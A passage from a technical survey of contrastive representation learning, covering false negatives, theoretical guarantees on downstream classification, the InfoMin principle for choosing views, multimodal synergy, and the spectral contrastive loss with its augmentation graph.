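A negative can share the anchor's class, which Arora and colleagues call a class collision. In a balanced dataset with $C$ classes, each negative has a $1/C$ chance of this. Choosing negatives still seems easier than choosing positives, since nearly any other item will do.

With a batch of 4,096 images, each view has 8,190 negatives. If there are 1,000 equally common classes, as in ImageNet, about 8 of these are false negatives, meaning they belong to the same class as the view. A batch of 256 gives 510 negatives, and with 10 classes about 51 of them are false. Larger batches raise the number of false negatives but not their share, which is about 0.1% with 1,000 classes and 10% with 10.

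More negatives also have advantages. Increasing the batch from 256 photographs to 4,096 raises the $\log K$ ceiling on the InfoNCE value from 9 bits to 13. It also increases the number of classes among an anchor's negatives from about 225 of 1,000 to about 983. If tankers and sailing boats never appeared in the same batch, the loss would not push their representations apart.

After 100 passes through the data, SimCLR reached 57.5% accuracy with batches of 256 and 64.8% with batches of 8,192. Much of this gap came from the learning rate. A rate better suited to small batches raised the first figure to 62.8%. After 800 passes, accuracy was 66.5% with the smaller batches and 69.1% with the larger ones, so 32 times as many negatives added at most 2.6 points.

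### A theory with hidden classes

Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019) gave the first guarantee that a low contrastive loss leads to good classification, in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*. They assume that the unlabelled data come from hidden classes, that each positive pair is drawn independently from the same class, and that negatives are drawn from the whole dataset. They also assume that downstream tasks involve classifying data into these same classes.

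Take one negative. For an anchor $x$, a positive $x^+$ and a negative $x^-$, the encoder $f$ incurs the loss

$$\log_2\!\Big(1+e^{-f(x)\cdot(f(x^+)-f(x^-))}\Big),$$

which is 1 if it scores the two candidates equally. The argument has two steps.

1. Replace $f(x^+)$ and $f(x^-)$ by the average vectors of their classes. The loss is convex, so this can only lower its expected value.
2. Split the cases. If the two classes differ, what remains is the loss of a simple classifier that compares $x$ with the two class averages. If the classes are the same, which happens with probability $\tau$ (here the collision probability, not the temperature), the averages cancel and the loss is exactly 1.

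The contrastive loss $L_{\text{con}}$ is therefore at least $(1-\tau)L_{\text{class}}+\tau$, where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the average loss on two-class tasks. Rearranged,

$$L_{\text{class}}\;\le\;\frac{L_{\text{con}}-\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

With four equally common kinds of subject, $\tau$ is 1/4, and a contrastive loss of 0.4 guarantees a classification loss of at most 0.2. With finite data there is also an error term, which shrinks as the data grow. The proof doesn't use mutual information. The assumption about positive pairs connects the representation to the classes.

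The bound is useful only if the contrastive loss can get close to $\tau$, and false negatives make this hard. When all three items are huskies, the loss is 1 if every husky has the same vector, and usually more if their vectors differ. Arora and colleagues show that the excess depends on how widely the vectors of a class are spread. With $k$ negatives and many more classes than negatives, the weight of this spread in the bound is roughly $k/C$, so the guarantee weakens as negatives are added. They also construct examples in which an encoder that maps everything to one point has a lower contrastive loss than one that separates the classes perfectly but spreads them widely.

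The experiments used labels to draw the positive pairs, to match the theory. On CIFAR-100, with four negatives, a linear classifier on the learned representations reached 93.2% accuracy on two-class tasks but only 36.9% on all 100 classes. Adding negatives helped only at first.

### Do many negatives hurt?

Ash, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Role of Negatives in Contrastive Representation Learning*, sharpened the bound and found that adding negatives covers more of the classes but also makes it more likely that some negatives share the anchor's class. In their bound, the best number of negatives is close to the number of classes.

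Ash and colleagues tested this by varying the number of negatives separately from the batch size, whereas most earlier experiments had changed the two together. On sentences from Wikipedia, where the class is the article a sentence comes from, accuracy rose quickly up to about 50 negatives, peaked, and then slowly fell. With more classes, the peak came at a larger number of negatives. Removing the false negatives improved accuracy, by 1.5% with 200 articles and 1,000 negatives. On images with SimCLR's augmentations, however, more negatives and larger batches tended to help, and they suspected that the highly tuned augmentations were responsible.

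*Understanding Negative Samples in Instance Discriminative Self-supervised Representation Learning* (Nozawa and Sato, 2021) explains why the original bound is so pessimistic. A game with even one false negative contributes nothing to the classification part of the bound. With 10 classes and 32 negatives, about 97% of games contain one, so the bound depends almost entirely on the remaining 3%. Yet the best results on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, came with more than 500 negatives. Nozawa and Sato's own bound instead uses the probability that a game contains every class. With 10 classes, an anchor and 32 negatives cover all of them about 72% of the time, and this probability keeps rising as negatives are added.

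In *Do More Negative Samples Necessarily Hurt in Contrastive Learning?*, Awasthi, Dikkala and Kamath (2022) kept the hidden classes but studied the encoder that minimises the loss instead of a bound that covers all encoders. If the classes don't overlap and are equally common, the best encoder maps each class to a single point, with the points as far apart as possible. For the four classes of spaniels, huskies, tankers and sailing boats, the points are the corners of a regular tetrahedron. This solution is the same for any number of negatives, so extra negatives cannot make it worse. They could not prove the same result for classes of unequal size. On CIFAR-10, again with positive pairs drawn by label, accuracy rose steadily as the number of negatives increased from 1 to 512.

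They also note that the reported harm from using many negatives is small, about one or two points, and may come from the optimiser, the limited data or the architecture. They add that more negatives did no apparent harm in Nozawa and Sato's experiments. The guarantee in *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) still has a term that grows with the number of negatives, though this again does not describe what a trained network does.

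The theorem of Awasthi and colleagues depends on how the positive pairs arise. In their model, photographs of two different huskies are often a positive pair, and the loss pulls them together more strongly than it pushes them apart when they appear as negatives. SimCLR never uses two different photographs as a positive pair, so its loss only pushes them apart, unless their augmented views happen to look alike. The proof that false negatives are harmless therefore doesn't carry over to SimCLR, even though experiments with SimCLR show little harm from large batches.

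### Correcting the negatives

One correction needs no labels, only a guess at how common the classes are. *A Survey on Data Curation for Visual Contrastive Learning* (2025) credits Chuang and colleagues with this reweighted, or debiased, loss. If a quarter of all photographs share the anchor's class, then the average score over random negatives is one quarter the average for the same class plus three quarters the average for other classes. The positive pair supplies an estimate for the same class, so we can solve for the rest. If random negatives score 2 on average and the positive pair scores 5, the true negatives score about

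$$\frac{2-\tfrac14\cdot 5}{\tfrac34}=1.$$

The loss then uses 1 in place of 2. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the guessed class frequency and on the assumption that an augmented copy of a husky scores like any other husky.

Other methods, according to the same survey, identify false negatives by their similarity to the anchor and either drop them or treat them as positives. *Discovering Global False Negatives On the Fly for Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) learns a similarity threshold for each anchor, so that it filters out a chosen fraction of the whole dataset rather than only the closest items in a batch. This improved training on images alone and on pairs of two kinds of data. The paper acknowledges that the benefit depends on how the downstream task defines a false negative. For example, a spaniel is a false negative for a husky if the task is to tell dogs from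 ships, but a valid negative if the task is to tell breeds apart.

The encoder learns most from hard negatives, which it places close to the anchor although they should be far from it. In the SimCLR experiments, two older losses that don't weight negatives by difficulty reached 50.9% and 51.6% accuracy. Picking harder negatives for them raised this to 57.5% and 57.9%, while SimCLR's own loss, which automatically weights negatives by similarity, reached 63.9%. *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (2020) proposes a sampling rule that favours close negatives by reweighting those already in the batch, without extra computation.

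Without labels, however, the negatives closest to the anchor are also the most likely to share its class. That is why Wu and colleagues got their best results on CIFAR-10 with negatives that were close but not the closest. *Contrastive Representation Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2025) considers training sets that contain only normal items, all of one class. No such compromise is possible there, because every negative shares the anchor's class, and contrastive training spreads out a group that it should keep compact.

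### The negatives decide which attribute the encoder learns

False negatives are not always a nuisance, as an experiment in *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (Tonmoy, 2026) shows. Tonmoy trained a model to match audio clips with captions. Adding a large amount of speech to the training data raised the model's accuracy at recognising spoken keywords from 13.3% to 89.4%, but lowered its accuracy at recognising a speaker's emotion from 34.8% to 21.1%.

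To train on more emotional speech, Tonmoy collected 29,428 clips whose captions all name a vocal emotion or a sound such as laughter, but continued training on them left emotion accuracy at 21.0%. A quarter as many clips from another collection, in which 91 actors speak the same twelve sentences in six emotions, raised it to 50.8%, while keyword accuracy fell only to 84.5%.

Tonmoy attributes this to the negatives. One caption in the large collection mentions a man yelling and ducks nearby. Hardly any other clip has ducks, so the model can find the right caption from the ducks and ignore the yelling. When the actors all speak the same sentences, the words and the scene no longer distinguish the clips, so the model has to use the tone of voice. Researchers call it feature suppression when a model fails to learn some features because easier ones are enough to make the loss low.

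Two further experiments used the same audio from the large collection. In the first, Tonmoy filled each batch with clips from similar scenes to make the captions harder to tell apart. Emotion accuracy was 22.2%, no better than the 23.1% with random batches, because the captions still differed in small details of scene, which were enough to find the right one. In the second, Tonmoy replaced the 25,392 different captions with 16 that describe only the emotional tone. Emotion accuracy rose from 22.1% to 31.0%, averaged over three runs, and keyword accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.3%.

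The new captions contain less information than the old ones. Tonmoy derived each one from the emotion word in the original caption, so by the data-processing inequality they cannot share more information with the audio than the originals did, and 16 captions can share at most 4 bits. The model learned more about emotion despite the lower mutual information, because emotion was the only thing left to match. It did so even with more false negatives, since 98% of clips now had another clip with exactly the same caption among their negatives.

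The results come from one model, and the gain (20.4% to 22.3%) was much smaller on a second test with improvised speech. Tonmoy also concedes that the 16 captions amount to class labels, so one could call the last experiment supervised training. But the original captions contained the same emotion words, and training on them had not helped.

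## InfoMin: views that share only what the task needs

Tonmoy's model learned more about emotion when the captions contained less information about anything else. Tian, Sun and colleagues had already proposed a general rule of this kind in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (2020). They argue that good views share as little information as possible while each still contains everything the task needs. They call this the InfoMin principle, as a counterpart to Linsker's InfoMax.

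### Sufficient and minimal encoders

Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be two views and $f_1$ the encoder of $v_1$. The encoder is *sufficient* if it keeps everything that $v_1$ reveals about $v_2$:

$$I(f_1(v_1);v_2)=I(v_1;v_2).$$

A sufficient encoder is *minimal* if no other sufficient encoder keeps less information about $v_1$. Suppose $v_1$ is the top half of a photograph and $v_2$ is the bottom half. An encoder that keeps the subject and the sky is sufficient, and so is one that keeps only the subject. Only the second is minimal, because it keeps 2 bits of information about the top half rather than 3.

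Now suppose somebody wants to predict a label $y$ from the photograph $x$. Tian and colleagues define the best views as the solution of

$$\min_{v_1,v_2} I(v_1;v_2)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(v_1;y)=I(v_2;y)=I(x;y).$$

The constraint requires each view on its own to be as informative about the label $y$ as the whole photograph. According to the InfoMin proposition, minimal sufficient encoders given such views produce a representation that contains all the information about $y$ and nothing else.

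The proof is short. If $v_1$ already contains everything about the label, $v_2$ has nothing to add, so $I(v_2;y\mid v_1)=0$. Splitting $I(v_2;v_1,y)$ in two different orders then gives

$$I(v_1;v_2)=I(v_2;y)+I(v_1;v_2\mid y)\;\ge\;I(x;y).$$

Views that satisfy the constraint therefore share at least the label information, and they share no more than that if they are independent given the label. A sufficient encoder keeps everything the views share, and a minimal sufficient encoder keeps nothing else, so in this case it keeps only the label information.

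### The three regimes in bits

Tian and colleagues distinguish three regimes. If the views share less than $I(x;y)$, there is *missing information*, and an encoder trained on them can't be expected to capture everything the task needs. If they share exactly the task's information, they are at the *sweet spot*. If they share more, the surplus is *excess noise*, which can make a later classifier generalise worse.

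Each photograph, before it is halved, contains 4 bits: 2 for the subject, 1 for the sky and 1 for the foreground. Here are three ways of making views, judged for three tasks.

| Views | Shared information | Dog or ship (1 bit) | Kind of subject (2 bits) | Clear or overcast (1 bit) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halves, blurred until only "dog" or "ship" is recognisable | 1 bit | Sweet spot | 1 bit missing | 1 bit missing |
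| Sharp halves | 2 bits | 1 bit of noise | Sweet spot | 1 bit missing |
| Two copies of the whole photograph | 4 bits | 3 bits of noise | 2 bits of noise | 3 bits of noise |

The same pair of views can be ideal for one task and useless for another. The sharp halves share 2 bits, which is more than the weather task needs, but neither bit is about the sky. Comparing amounts of information is therefore not enough, and the requirement that the views keep the information the task needs matters as much as minimising what they share.

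The constraint also requires knowing the task. If the photograph determines the label, two views that each contain only the label "husky" would be optimal, but producing them requires already having the labels. In practice people guess which changes won't affect the task, and *A Tutorial on Discriminative Clustering and Mutual Information* (2025) notes that the right augmentations may not be obvious for every kind of data.

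InfoMin is compatible with InfoMax because the two apply to different choices. InfoMax applies to training, which takes the views as given and maximises the information between their representations. By the data-processing inequality, this information can never exceed $I(v_1;v_2)$. InfoMin applies to the design of the views, which sets that limit and determines what information the representations can share.

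The proposition also assumes minimal encoders, which maximising information doesn't produce. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning from several kinds of data, makes this point about InfoNCE. If trained encoders are nearly minimal, the alignment term in the loss is the more likely reason.

### Looking for the sweet spot

Tian and colleagues varied only the views during training and plotted the InfoNCE estimate against the accuracy of a linear probe. In one experiment, they cut two patches of 64 × 64 pixels from a high-resolution photograph, with the second shifted down and to the right by between 64 and 384 pixels. The estimate fell as the distance grew, while accuracy on STL-10 and CIFAR-10 rose up to 128 pixels and then fell.

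Other ways of making views gave parts of the same curve:

- **Colour channels.** One view was a single channel and the other view the remaining two. Splitting brightness from colour shares less information than splitting red from green and blue, and it gave better classification and better segmentation of indoor scenes. Accuracy kept rising as the estimate fell, so none of the standard colour spaces went past the sweet spot.
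- **Cropping.** Accuracy peaked when crops could be as small as 20% of the image. The 8% limit common in supervised training, which SimCLR also uses, cost more than a point with a nonlinear projection head.
- **Colour distortion.** Accuracy peaked at the strength SimCLR uses, and fell on either side of it.

The curve has limits, because two pairs of views can have the same estimated information but different accuracy, depending on what they share. In a further experiment, Tian and colleagues blurred an image to make one view and used the fine detail removed by the blur as the other. The estimated information was highest at a blur width of 0.7. As the blur increased from there, the estimate fell, while accuracy rose to a peak at 1.0 and then dropped. As the blur decreased from 0.7, the estimate and accuracy fell together.

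Their synthetic videos show this dependence. In each video, a handwritten digit drifts across a background photograph. One view is the first ten frames, and the other is a single later image built to share chosen properties with the video. Linear models then predicted the digit, the background class and the digit's position. The digit and the background each have ten classes, so guessing either one is wrong 90% of the time.

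| What the views share | Digit error (%) | Background error (%) | Position error (pixels) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit | 16.8 | 88.6 | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6 | 51.7 | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9 | 87.6 | 3.95 |
| Digit and position | 14.5 | 88.9 | 13.7 |
| All three | 88.8 | 56.3 | 16.2 |
| Trained on labels | 3.4 | 45.3 | 0.93 |

The row with all three properties is a problem for the theory. Those views contain everything about the digit, so a sufficient encoder would have kept it, and the excess information would only have added some noise. Instead, a linear classifier could not read the digit from the representation. The model needs at most 7 bits to find the true partner among the 128 candidates in each game, and the background alone probably provides them. Excess information does more harm here than the three regimes suggest, because it can displace the useful information.

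For ImageNet, Tian and colleagues combined stronger augmentations, including random image operations and a branch that shuffles pieces of the picture like a jigsaw. A linear probe on a ResNet-50 reached 73.0%, a record in 2020. SimCLR had reached 69.3%, but MoCo v2 is a closer comparison because it used the same network, a similar projection head and equally long training. MoCo v2 reached 71.1%, so the new views added about two points. ReLICv2, from DeepMind, reached 77.1% with the same network in 2022, and Meta's DINOv2 reached 86.5% in 2023 with a far larger network and 142 million training images.

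### Learning the views

If the sweet spot can be defined, perhaps a network can find it. Tian and colleagues trained a generator $g$ that recolours every pixel by an invertible function, after which they split the three new channels into two views. The generator works against the encoders:

$$\min_g\max_{f_1,f_2} I_{\text{NCE}}\big(g(X)_1;\,g(X)_{2:3}\big).$$

This formula combines InfoMin and InfoMax but lacks the constraint that the views keep the information the task needs. Without it, the generator usually removed too much shared information, and repeated runs with the same settings differed widely. Adding two classifiers, trained on 5,000 labelled images to keep the label predictable from each view, fixed both problems.

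| Views from | STL-10 accuracy, red/green/blue (%) | STL-10 accuracy, brightness/colour (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original channels | 81.5 | 86.6 |
| Generator without labels | 82.4 | 84.3 |
| Generator with labels only | 79.9 | 78.5 |
| Generator with both terms | 86.0 | 87.0 |

With the full objective, the generator turned a poor colour space into one about as good as the much older hand-designed space that separates brightness from colour. It barely improved on the hand-designed space.

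In *Contrastive Representation Learning with Trainable Augmentation Channel*, Koyama, Minami and colleagues (2021) had to increase the information instead of reducing it. They placed each MNIST digit at one of nine positions on a large blank canvas and took small crops at any of 289 locations. SimCLR chooses crops uniformly, and every crop that misses the digit is the same empty square, so it learns to treat different digits alike. A linear probe reached 46.0% accuracy on SimCLR's representations and 89.9% on the raw pixels.

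Koyama and colleagues treated cropping as part of the encoder and trained the probability of each crop, for each image, to maximise the information between the image and its representation. The learned crops overlapped the digit 99.8% of the time, and accuracy rose to 97.3%. The method needed an extra term that favours varied crops. Without it, training sometimes settled on the single most recognisable crop of each image, and the representation then failed to generalise. They point out that an adversarial generator would do badly here, because the views that share least are two empty squares.

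Their result is consistent with Tian and colleagues' because uniform crops of a mostly empty canvas fall in the regime of missing information. They also use it to qualify the argument of Tschannen and colleagues, whose invertible encoders preserve what a view contains but can't recover what the augmentation removed. On this reading, mutual information is a poor guide to the encoder but may still be useful for choosing augmentations. The evidence so far comes from a small dataset built to make cropping fail.

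More recent work uses the principle loosely. *Augmentation Strategy for DINO in Glaucoma Classification* (2026) applies it to DINO, in which a student network learns to match a teacher network's output. The two networks' views should share little beyond what the diagnosis needs. The paper acknowledges that this constraint cannot be satisfied exactly and uses it to motivate the design, accepting a small loss of relevant information for a larger reduction in irrelevant variation.

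### Information that only one view contains

Wang, Guo and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* (2022) that a minimal representation is a poor choice when the views are well chosen for one task but the encoder is used for another. Their example is a video with its soundtrack, where the shared information is enough to identify a person but not to track an object.

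For a task $T$, they prove that the minimal representation $z^{\min}$ of $v_1$ satisfies

$$I(v_1;T)=I(z^{\min};T)+I(v_1;T\mid v_2).$$

The last term is the task information that $v_1$ contains and $v_2$ lacks, and the minimal representation loses all of it. Any other sufficient representation contains at least as much about the task as the minimal one. If the task is to tell a clear sky from an overcast one and $v_1$ is the top half, the minimal encoder keeps only the subject and loses the one bit of task information. Wang and colleagues also give an upper bound on the lowest error any classifier could reach. In the sky example, the bound is 50% for the minimal representation, the same as guessing, and zero for one that keeps everything in the top half. In general, though, the theorem compares only upper bounds, so it suggests but doesn't guarantee that the minimal representation does worse.

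Their remedy is to put back some of Linsker's InfoMax. Alongside the usual objective, training also maximises the information between each representation and its own view:

$$\max\; I(z_1;z_2)+\lambda_1 I(z_1;v_1)+\lambda_2 I(z_2;v_2).$$

They tried two ways of raising the added terms. One reconstructs the view from its representation. The other adds noise to the representations and pushes those of different views apart, which amounts to a uniformity term. They applied both to SimCLR, trained a linear probe on the output of the main network, and tested it on the training dataset and on others.

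| Trained on → tested on | SimCLR (%) | With reconstruction (%) | With noise and repulsion (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10 | 85.76 | 85.78 | 85.45 |
| CIFAR-10 → textures | 29.52 | 33.67 | 34.52 |
| CIFAR-10 → flowers | 42.81 | 54.16 | 54.10 |
| STL-10 → traffic signs | 80.25 | 94.73 | 87.77 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet | 61.01 | 61.60 | 61.37 |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-100 | 59.86 | 63.56 | 61.99 |

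The gains are mostly on new datasets, as the theory predicts, and small on the training dataset, where the augmentations suit the classes. Also consistent with the theory, plain SimCLR became more accurate on CIFAR-10 and less accurate on the other datasets when trained on CIFAR-10 for longer. Accuracy on new datasets rose and then fell as the weight $\lambda$ increased, so keeping too much information about the input also reduces accuracy.

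In another test, Wang and colleagues added terms that remove whatever the two views don't share. Accuracy hardly changed, which they take as evidence that SimCLR's representations are already close to minimal. They acknowledge that they lacked the resources to run SimCLR's best ImageNet settings. Their baseline of 61.0% is well below the published 69.3%, so the gains might be smaller with a stronger baseline.

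Other researchers still want minimal representations. *MEASURE* (2025), a method for classifying stages of sleep, treats information the views don't share as superfluous, to help the model work on data from new sources. Wen and colleagues also review methods that improved on CLIP by penalising information that only the image or only the text contains. Both sides can be right, because unshared information may be noise from one recording device or may be what the next task requires, and nobody can tell which without knowing the task.

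### When the answer needs both modalities

The assumption that everything useful is shared is called *multi-view redundancy*. For two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$, it requires both $I(X_1;Y\mid X_2)$ and $I(X_2;Y\mid X_1)$ to be close to zero. It is most doubtful when the sources are different modalities, such as images, text and sensor readings, because people usually record a second modality to capture what the first one misses. Wen and colleagues cite a study of cameras and laser scanners in which lower mutual information between the two sensors was associated with more accurate 3D object detection.

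Liang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Factorized Contrastive Learning*, show that standard contrastive learning loses exactly the sum of those two quantities if it learns minimal sufficient representations. On synthetic data with known hidden variables, the standard method captured about 12 bits about the variables that both modalities shared, but only about 4 bits about those that belonged to one modality. Their method, FactorCL, learns separate representations for shared and unshared information, and captured about 10 bits about the shared variables and 7 about the others.

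To decide without labels which unshared information matters, FactorCL follows Tian and colleagues in assuming optimal augmentations, meaning that an item and its augmented copy share only what the task needs. In detecting sarcasm in television dialogue, it reached 55.8%, compared with 53.5% for the standard method. The version that used labels during training reached 69.9%, so most of the useful information was present but the augmentations did not single it out.

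A task can also depend on the combination of two sources. Suppose the task is to tell whether a photograph's sky and foreground match, where a clear sky matches a light foreground and an overcast sky matches a dark one. The top half shows only the sky and the bottom half only the foreground. The two are independent, and each has two equally likely states. Neither half alone gives any information about the answer, but together they determine it. Information theorists call this *synergy*, and here it is 1 bit. No pair of views made by separating the halves can satisfy the InfoMin constraint for this task.

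An older assumption, that the two views are independent given the label, also rules out synergy, meaning information about the label that is available only from both views together. *Structured Latent Modeling for Supervised Multimodal Information Decomposition* (2026) stresses that this assumption does not imply the views are redundant, since each may still hold evidence of its own.

In *What to align in multimodal contrastive learning?*, Dufumier, Castillo Navarro and colleagues (2024) proposed CoMM, which contrasts two augmented versions of a whole multimodal input, such as an image with its text. A single network first fuses the modalities, so the representation can contain information that only their combination reveals. The theory again assumes augmentations that keep exactly the information the task needs. Their example is a photograph captioned "a yellow flower". Shifting the photograph's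 colours leaves the word "yellow" in the caption, so a model given both loses nothing, whereas a model that matches image to text loses the shared colour.

In practice, CoMM learns synergy less well than the other kinds of information. *SynCo* (Yarici and AlRegib, 2026) adds a loss term aimed at synergy. A linear model predicts the fused representation from the representations of the separate modalities. *SynCo* subtracts this prediction and trains the remainder with its own contrastive loss, since whatever the separate representations cannot linearly predict should contain the synergy.

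The experiments on InfoMin use pairs of synthetic images that vary in shape, texture and colour. One task is to identify the shape that both images share, another is to identify the texture of the first image, and the third is to decide whether the first image's texture and the second image's colour match under a fixed code.

| Method | Shared shape (%) | Texture of one image (%) | Do texture and colour match? (%) |
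| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Contrast between the two images | 100.0 | 11.6 | 50.0 |
| The same, plus contrast within each image | 99.7 | 86.9 | 50.0 |
| CoMM | 99.9 | 86.6 | 71.6 |
| SynCo | 99.9 | 90.2 | 77.6 |

The texture column clearly shows that contrast between modalities discards what only one of them contains. The 50% in the last column shows that the answer is not linearly readable, but leaves open whether the information is gone. During pretraining, every pair followed the code, so one image's texture determined the other's colour, and the two images shared $\log_2 10=3.3$ bits about it. Ordinary contrast should therefore have favoured learning both. But if each texture and each colour is equally common among matching and non-matching pairs, the two kinds of pair look the same on average, and the usual linear probe on two separate vectors scores 50% even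 when the vectors record texture and colour perfectly.

An ablation by Yarici and AlRegib illustrates that how much information a representation contains is different from how easily it can be read out. When they replaced the linear predictor with a transformer, a much more flexible network, accuracy on the matching task fell from 77.6% to 66.5%, because the transformer could account for more of the synergy and left less in the remainder.

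On four real-data classification tasks, SynCo averaged 67.3%, compared with 64.4% for CoMM and 54.5% for ordinary contrast between modalities. The gain over ordinary contrast varied by task. Accuracy rose from 53.5% to 67.0% for detecting sarcasm, where tone and words can contradict each other, but only from 66.7% to 67.9% for diagnosing patients from hospital records.

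## How overlapping augmentations can produce classes, and what labelling errors cost

SimCLR's loss pushes apart the representations of photographs of two different huskies, yet a linear probe on those representations sorts photographs by class fairly well. Arora and colleagues assumed that positive pairs are independent draws from one class, but two crops of the same photograph resemble each other far more than independent draws would. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) instead relies on overlap between the augmentations of different photographs. If two photographs of huskies can produce nearly the same crop, then pulling together the crops of each photograph also pulls the two photographs together.

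### A graph of views

In a simple example, a dataset has four photographs, of a spaniel, a husky, a tanker and a sailing boat, and a random crop of each photograph shows one of two things with equal probability.

| Photograph | A crop only this photograph gives | A crop another photograph also gives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spaniel | Spaniel's face | Paw on grass |
| Husky | Husky's face | Paw on grass |
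| Tanker | Tanker's deck | Hull in water |
| Sailing boat | Sail | Hull in water |

There are six different views. In the *augmentation graph* of HaoChen and colleagues, each view is a node, and an edge joins two views if a single photograph can produce both. The weight of the edge is the probability of getting that pair by picking a photograph at random and cropping it twice:

$$w_{xx'}=\mathbb E_{\bar x}\big[A(x\mid\bar x)\,A(x'\mid\bar x)\big],$$

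where $A(x\mid\bar x)$ is the probability that photograph $\bar x$ gives view $x$. The spaniel's face followed by the paw has weight 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16. The two dogs' faces have weight 0, since no photograph shows both, but a path leads from one face to the other through the paw. No path leads from a dog to a ship. The graph therefore falls into two pieces that match the classes, although nobody has used a label.

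HaoChen and colleagues designed a loss that finds such pieces, the *spectral contrastive loss*:

$$\mathcal L(f)=-2\,\mathbb E\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb E\big[(f(x)^\top f(x^-))^2\big].$$

Here $x^+$ is the other view in a positive pair and $x^-$ is a negative. Up to a constant, the loss equals the average of $(f(x)^\top f(x^-)-r)^2$ over chance pairs, where $r$ is the density ratio. This follows from expanding the square, because the average of $r\,f(x)^\top f(x^-)$ over chance pairs equals the average of $f(x)^\top f(x^+)$ over positive pairs. So training factorises the same table of density ratios as in the experiments on estimators, but without taking logarithms.

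In the example, the ratio is 4 for the spaniel's face with itself, 2 for the face with the paw, and 0 for the two faces. If the vectors have only two dimensions, the best encoder maps every dog view to $(\sqrt2,0)$ and every ship view to $(0,\sqrt2)$, up to a rotation. The two faces end up at the same point because each has to match the paw and no coordinate is left to separate them.

With four output coordinates, the encoder can reproduce the table exactly. The dogs use two of the coordinates, with $(\sqrt2,\sqrt2)$ for the spaniel's face, $(\sqrt2,0)$ for the paw and $(\sqrt2,-\sqrt2)$ for the husky's face, and the ships use the other two. A linear probe can now separate the breeds as well, and it can still identify dogs from a single coordinate.

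### Why a linear probe can find the pieces

In general, the optimal encoder learns the patterns over the views that change least along the edges. A pattern $h$ assigns a number to every view, and its cost is

$$\frac{\mathbb E\big[(h(x)-h(x^+))^2\big]}{2\,\mathbb E\big[h(x)^2\big]}.$$

The possible penalties are the eigenvalues of the graph's normalised Laplacian matrix, which in the example are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The two patterns with eigenvalue 0 are constant on the dogs and on the ships. The two with eigenvalue 0.5 separate the spaniel from the husky and the tanker from the sailing boat. An encoder that outputs vectors of $k$ numbers learns the $k$ patterns with the smallest eigenvalues.

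The class is also a pattern, with 1 for dog and 0 for ship. Let $a$ be the error of the best possible classifier that guesses a photograph's class from one view. Two views of a photograph then get different guesses with probability at most $2a$, so the class pattern changes little along the edges. Split it into a part that the $k$ learned patterns can express and a remainder, and let $g$ be the cost of the cheapest pattern the encoder didn't learn. The remainder costs at least $g$ times its mean square, so

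$$g\cdot\mathbb E\big[\text{remainder}^2\big]\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(h(x)-h(x^+))^2\big]\;\le\;a.$$

The expressible part is a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs, which is what a linear probe computes. The probe's mean squared error is therefore at most $a/g$. Wherever the probe disagrees with the best classifier, its output is on the wrong side of 1/2 and the squared error is at least 1/4, so they disagree on at most a fraction $4a/g$ of the views.

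A class can consist of several disconnected pieces of the graph. Even if no chain of crops links spaniels to huskies, a probe can learn "dog" as the union of two pieces, provided the vectors have enough dimensions to represent both. HaoChen and colleagues count this as an advantage over earlier theories that needed the pieces to match the classes exactly.

The graph contains every photograph that could occur, not only those in the training set. Two photographs in a real dataset almost never give the same crop, so a graph of the training set would have almost no edges between photographs. Among all possible photographs, a long sequence of bulldogs, each resembling the next, may link two very different French bulldogs. The theory relies on the network to generalise from the photographs it has seen to this larger graph. The number of photographs required grows only polynomially if the network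 can represent the right patterns and isn't too flexible. The argument fails if this overlap is missing even among all possible photographs.

The loss also works in practice. In linear probes, it reached 92.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 800 passes through the data, compared with 90.6% for SimCLR, and 67.0% on ImageNet after 100 passes, compared with 66.5% for SimCLR.

Cheng, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding InfoNCE*, reach a related result for the standard loss. They calculate the share of the total score that a pair of views should receive when the gradient of InfoNCE is zero. Their formula can be rewritten as $r/(r+n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of samples, so this share again depends only on the density ratio. In a small synthetic test, the predicted shares were about 0.001, and the measured shares differed from them by an average of 0.00003 or less.

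### Linking a class through shared crops

Taking $a$ to be small is an assumption about augmentations. In *Chaos is a Ladder*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) state its strictest form, *label consistency*, which requires the two views in a positive pair always to have the same class. They call it "natural and minimal", on the grounds that cropping, flipping and colour distortion hardly ever change what an image shows.

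Label consistency alone does not guarantee good classification. If the augmentations are so weak that no two photographs share a view, the shuffling argument of Wu and colleagues still applies, and a classifier trained on an encoder with the lowest possible loss may do little better than guessing.

Wang and colleagues therefore add a second assumption, that chains of shared views link all the photographs of a class. Two different cars, for example, can look almost identical when cropped to a wheel. If training brings all views of each photograph within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other, and any two photographs of a class are at most $D$ links apart, their representations are at most about $D\varepsilon$ apart. With $\varepsilon=0$ the whole class maps to one point, so uniformity can only spread the classes apart.

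Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, extend this result to views that sometimes change class. Let $a$ now be the probability that the two views in a positive pair have different classes. After a correction for the numbers of negatives and classes, the classification loss exceeds the contrastive loss by at most

$$2D\varepsilon+4\sqrt a+\frac{e}{\sqrt M}$$

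nats, where $M$ is the number of negatives. With SimCLR's 8,190 negatives the last term is 0.03. An error rate of just 1% makes the middle term 0.4, which is substantial when uniform guessing among ten classes costs 2.3 nats. Unlike the guarantee of Arora and colleagues, this bound becomes tighter as negatives are added.

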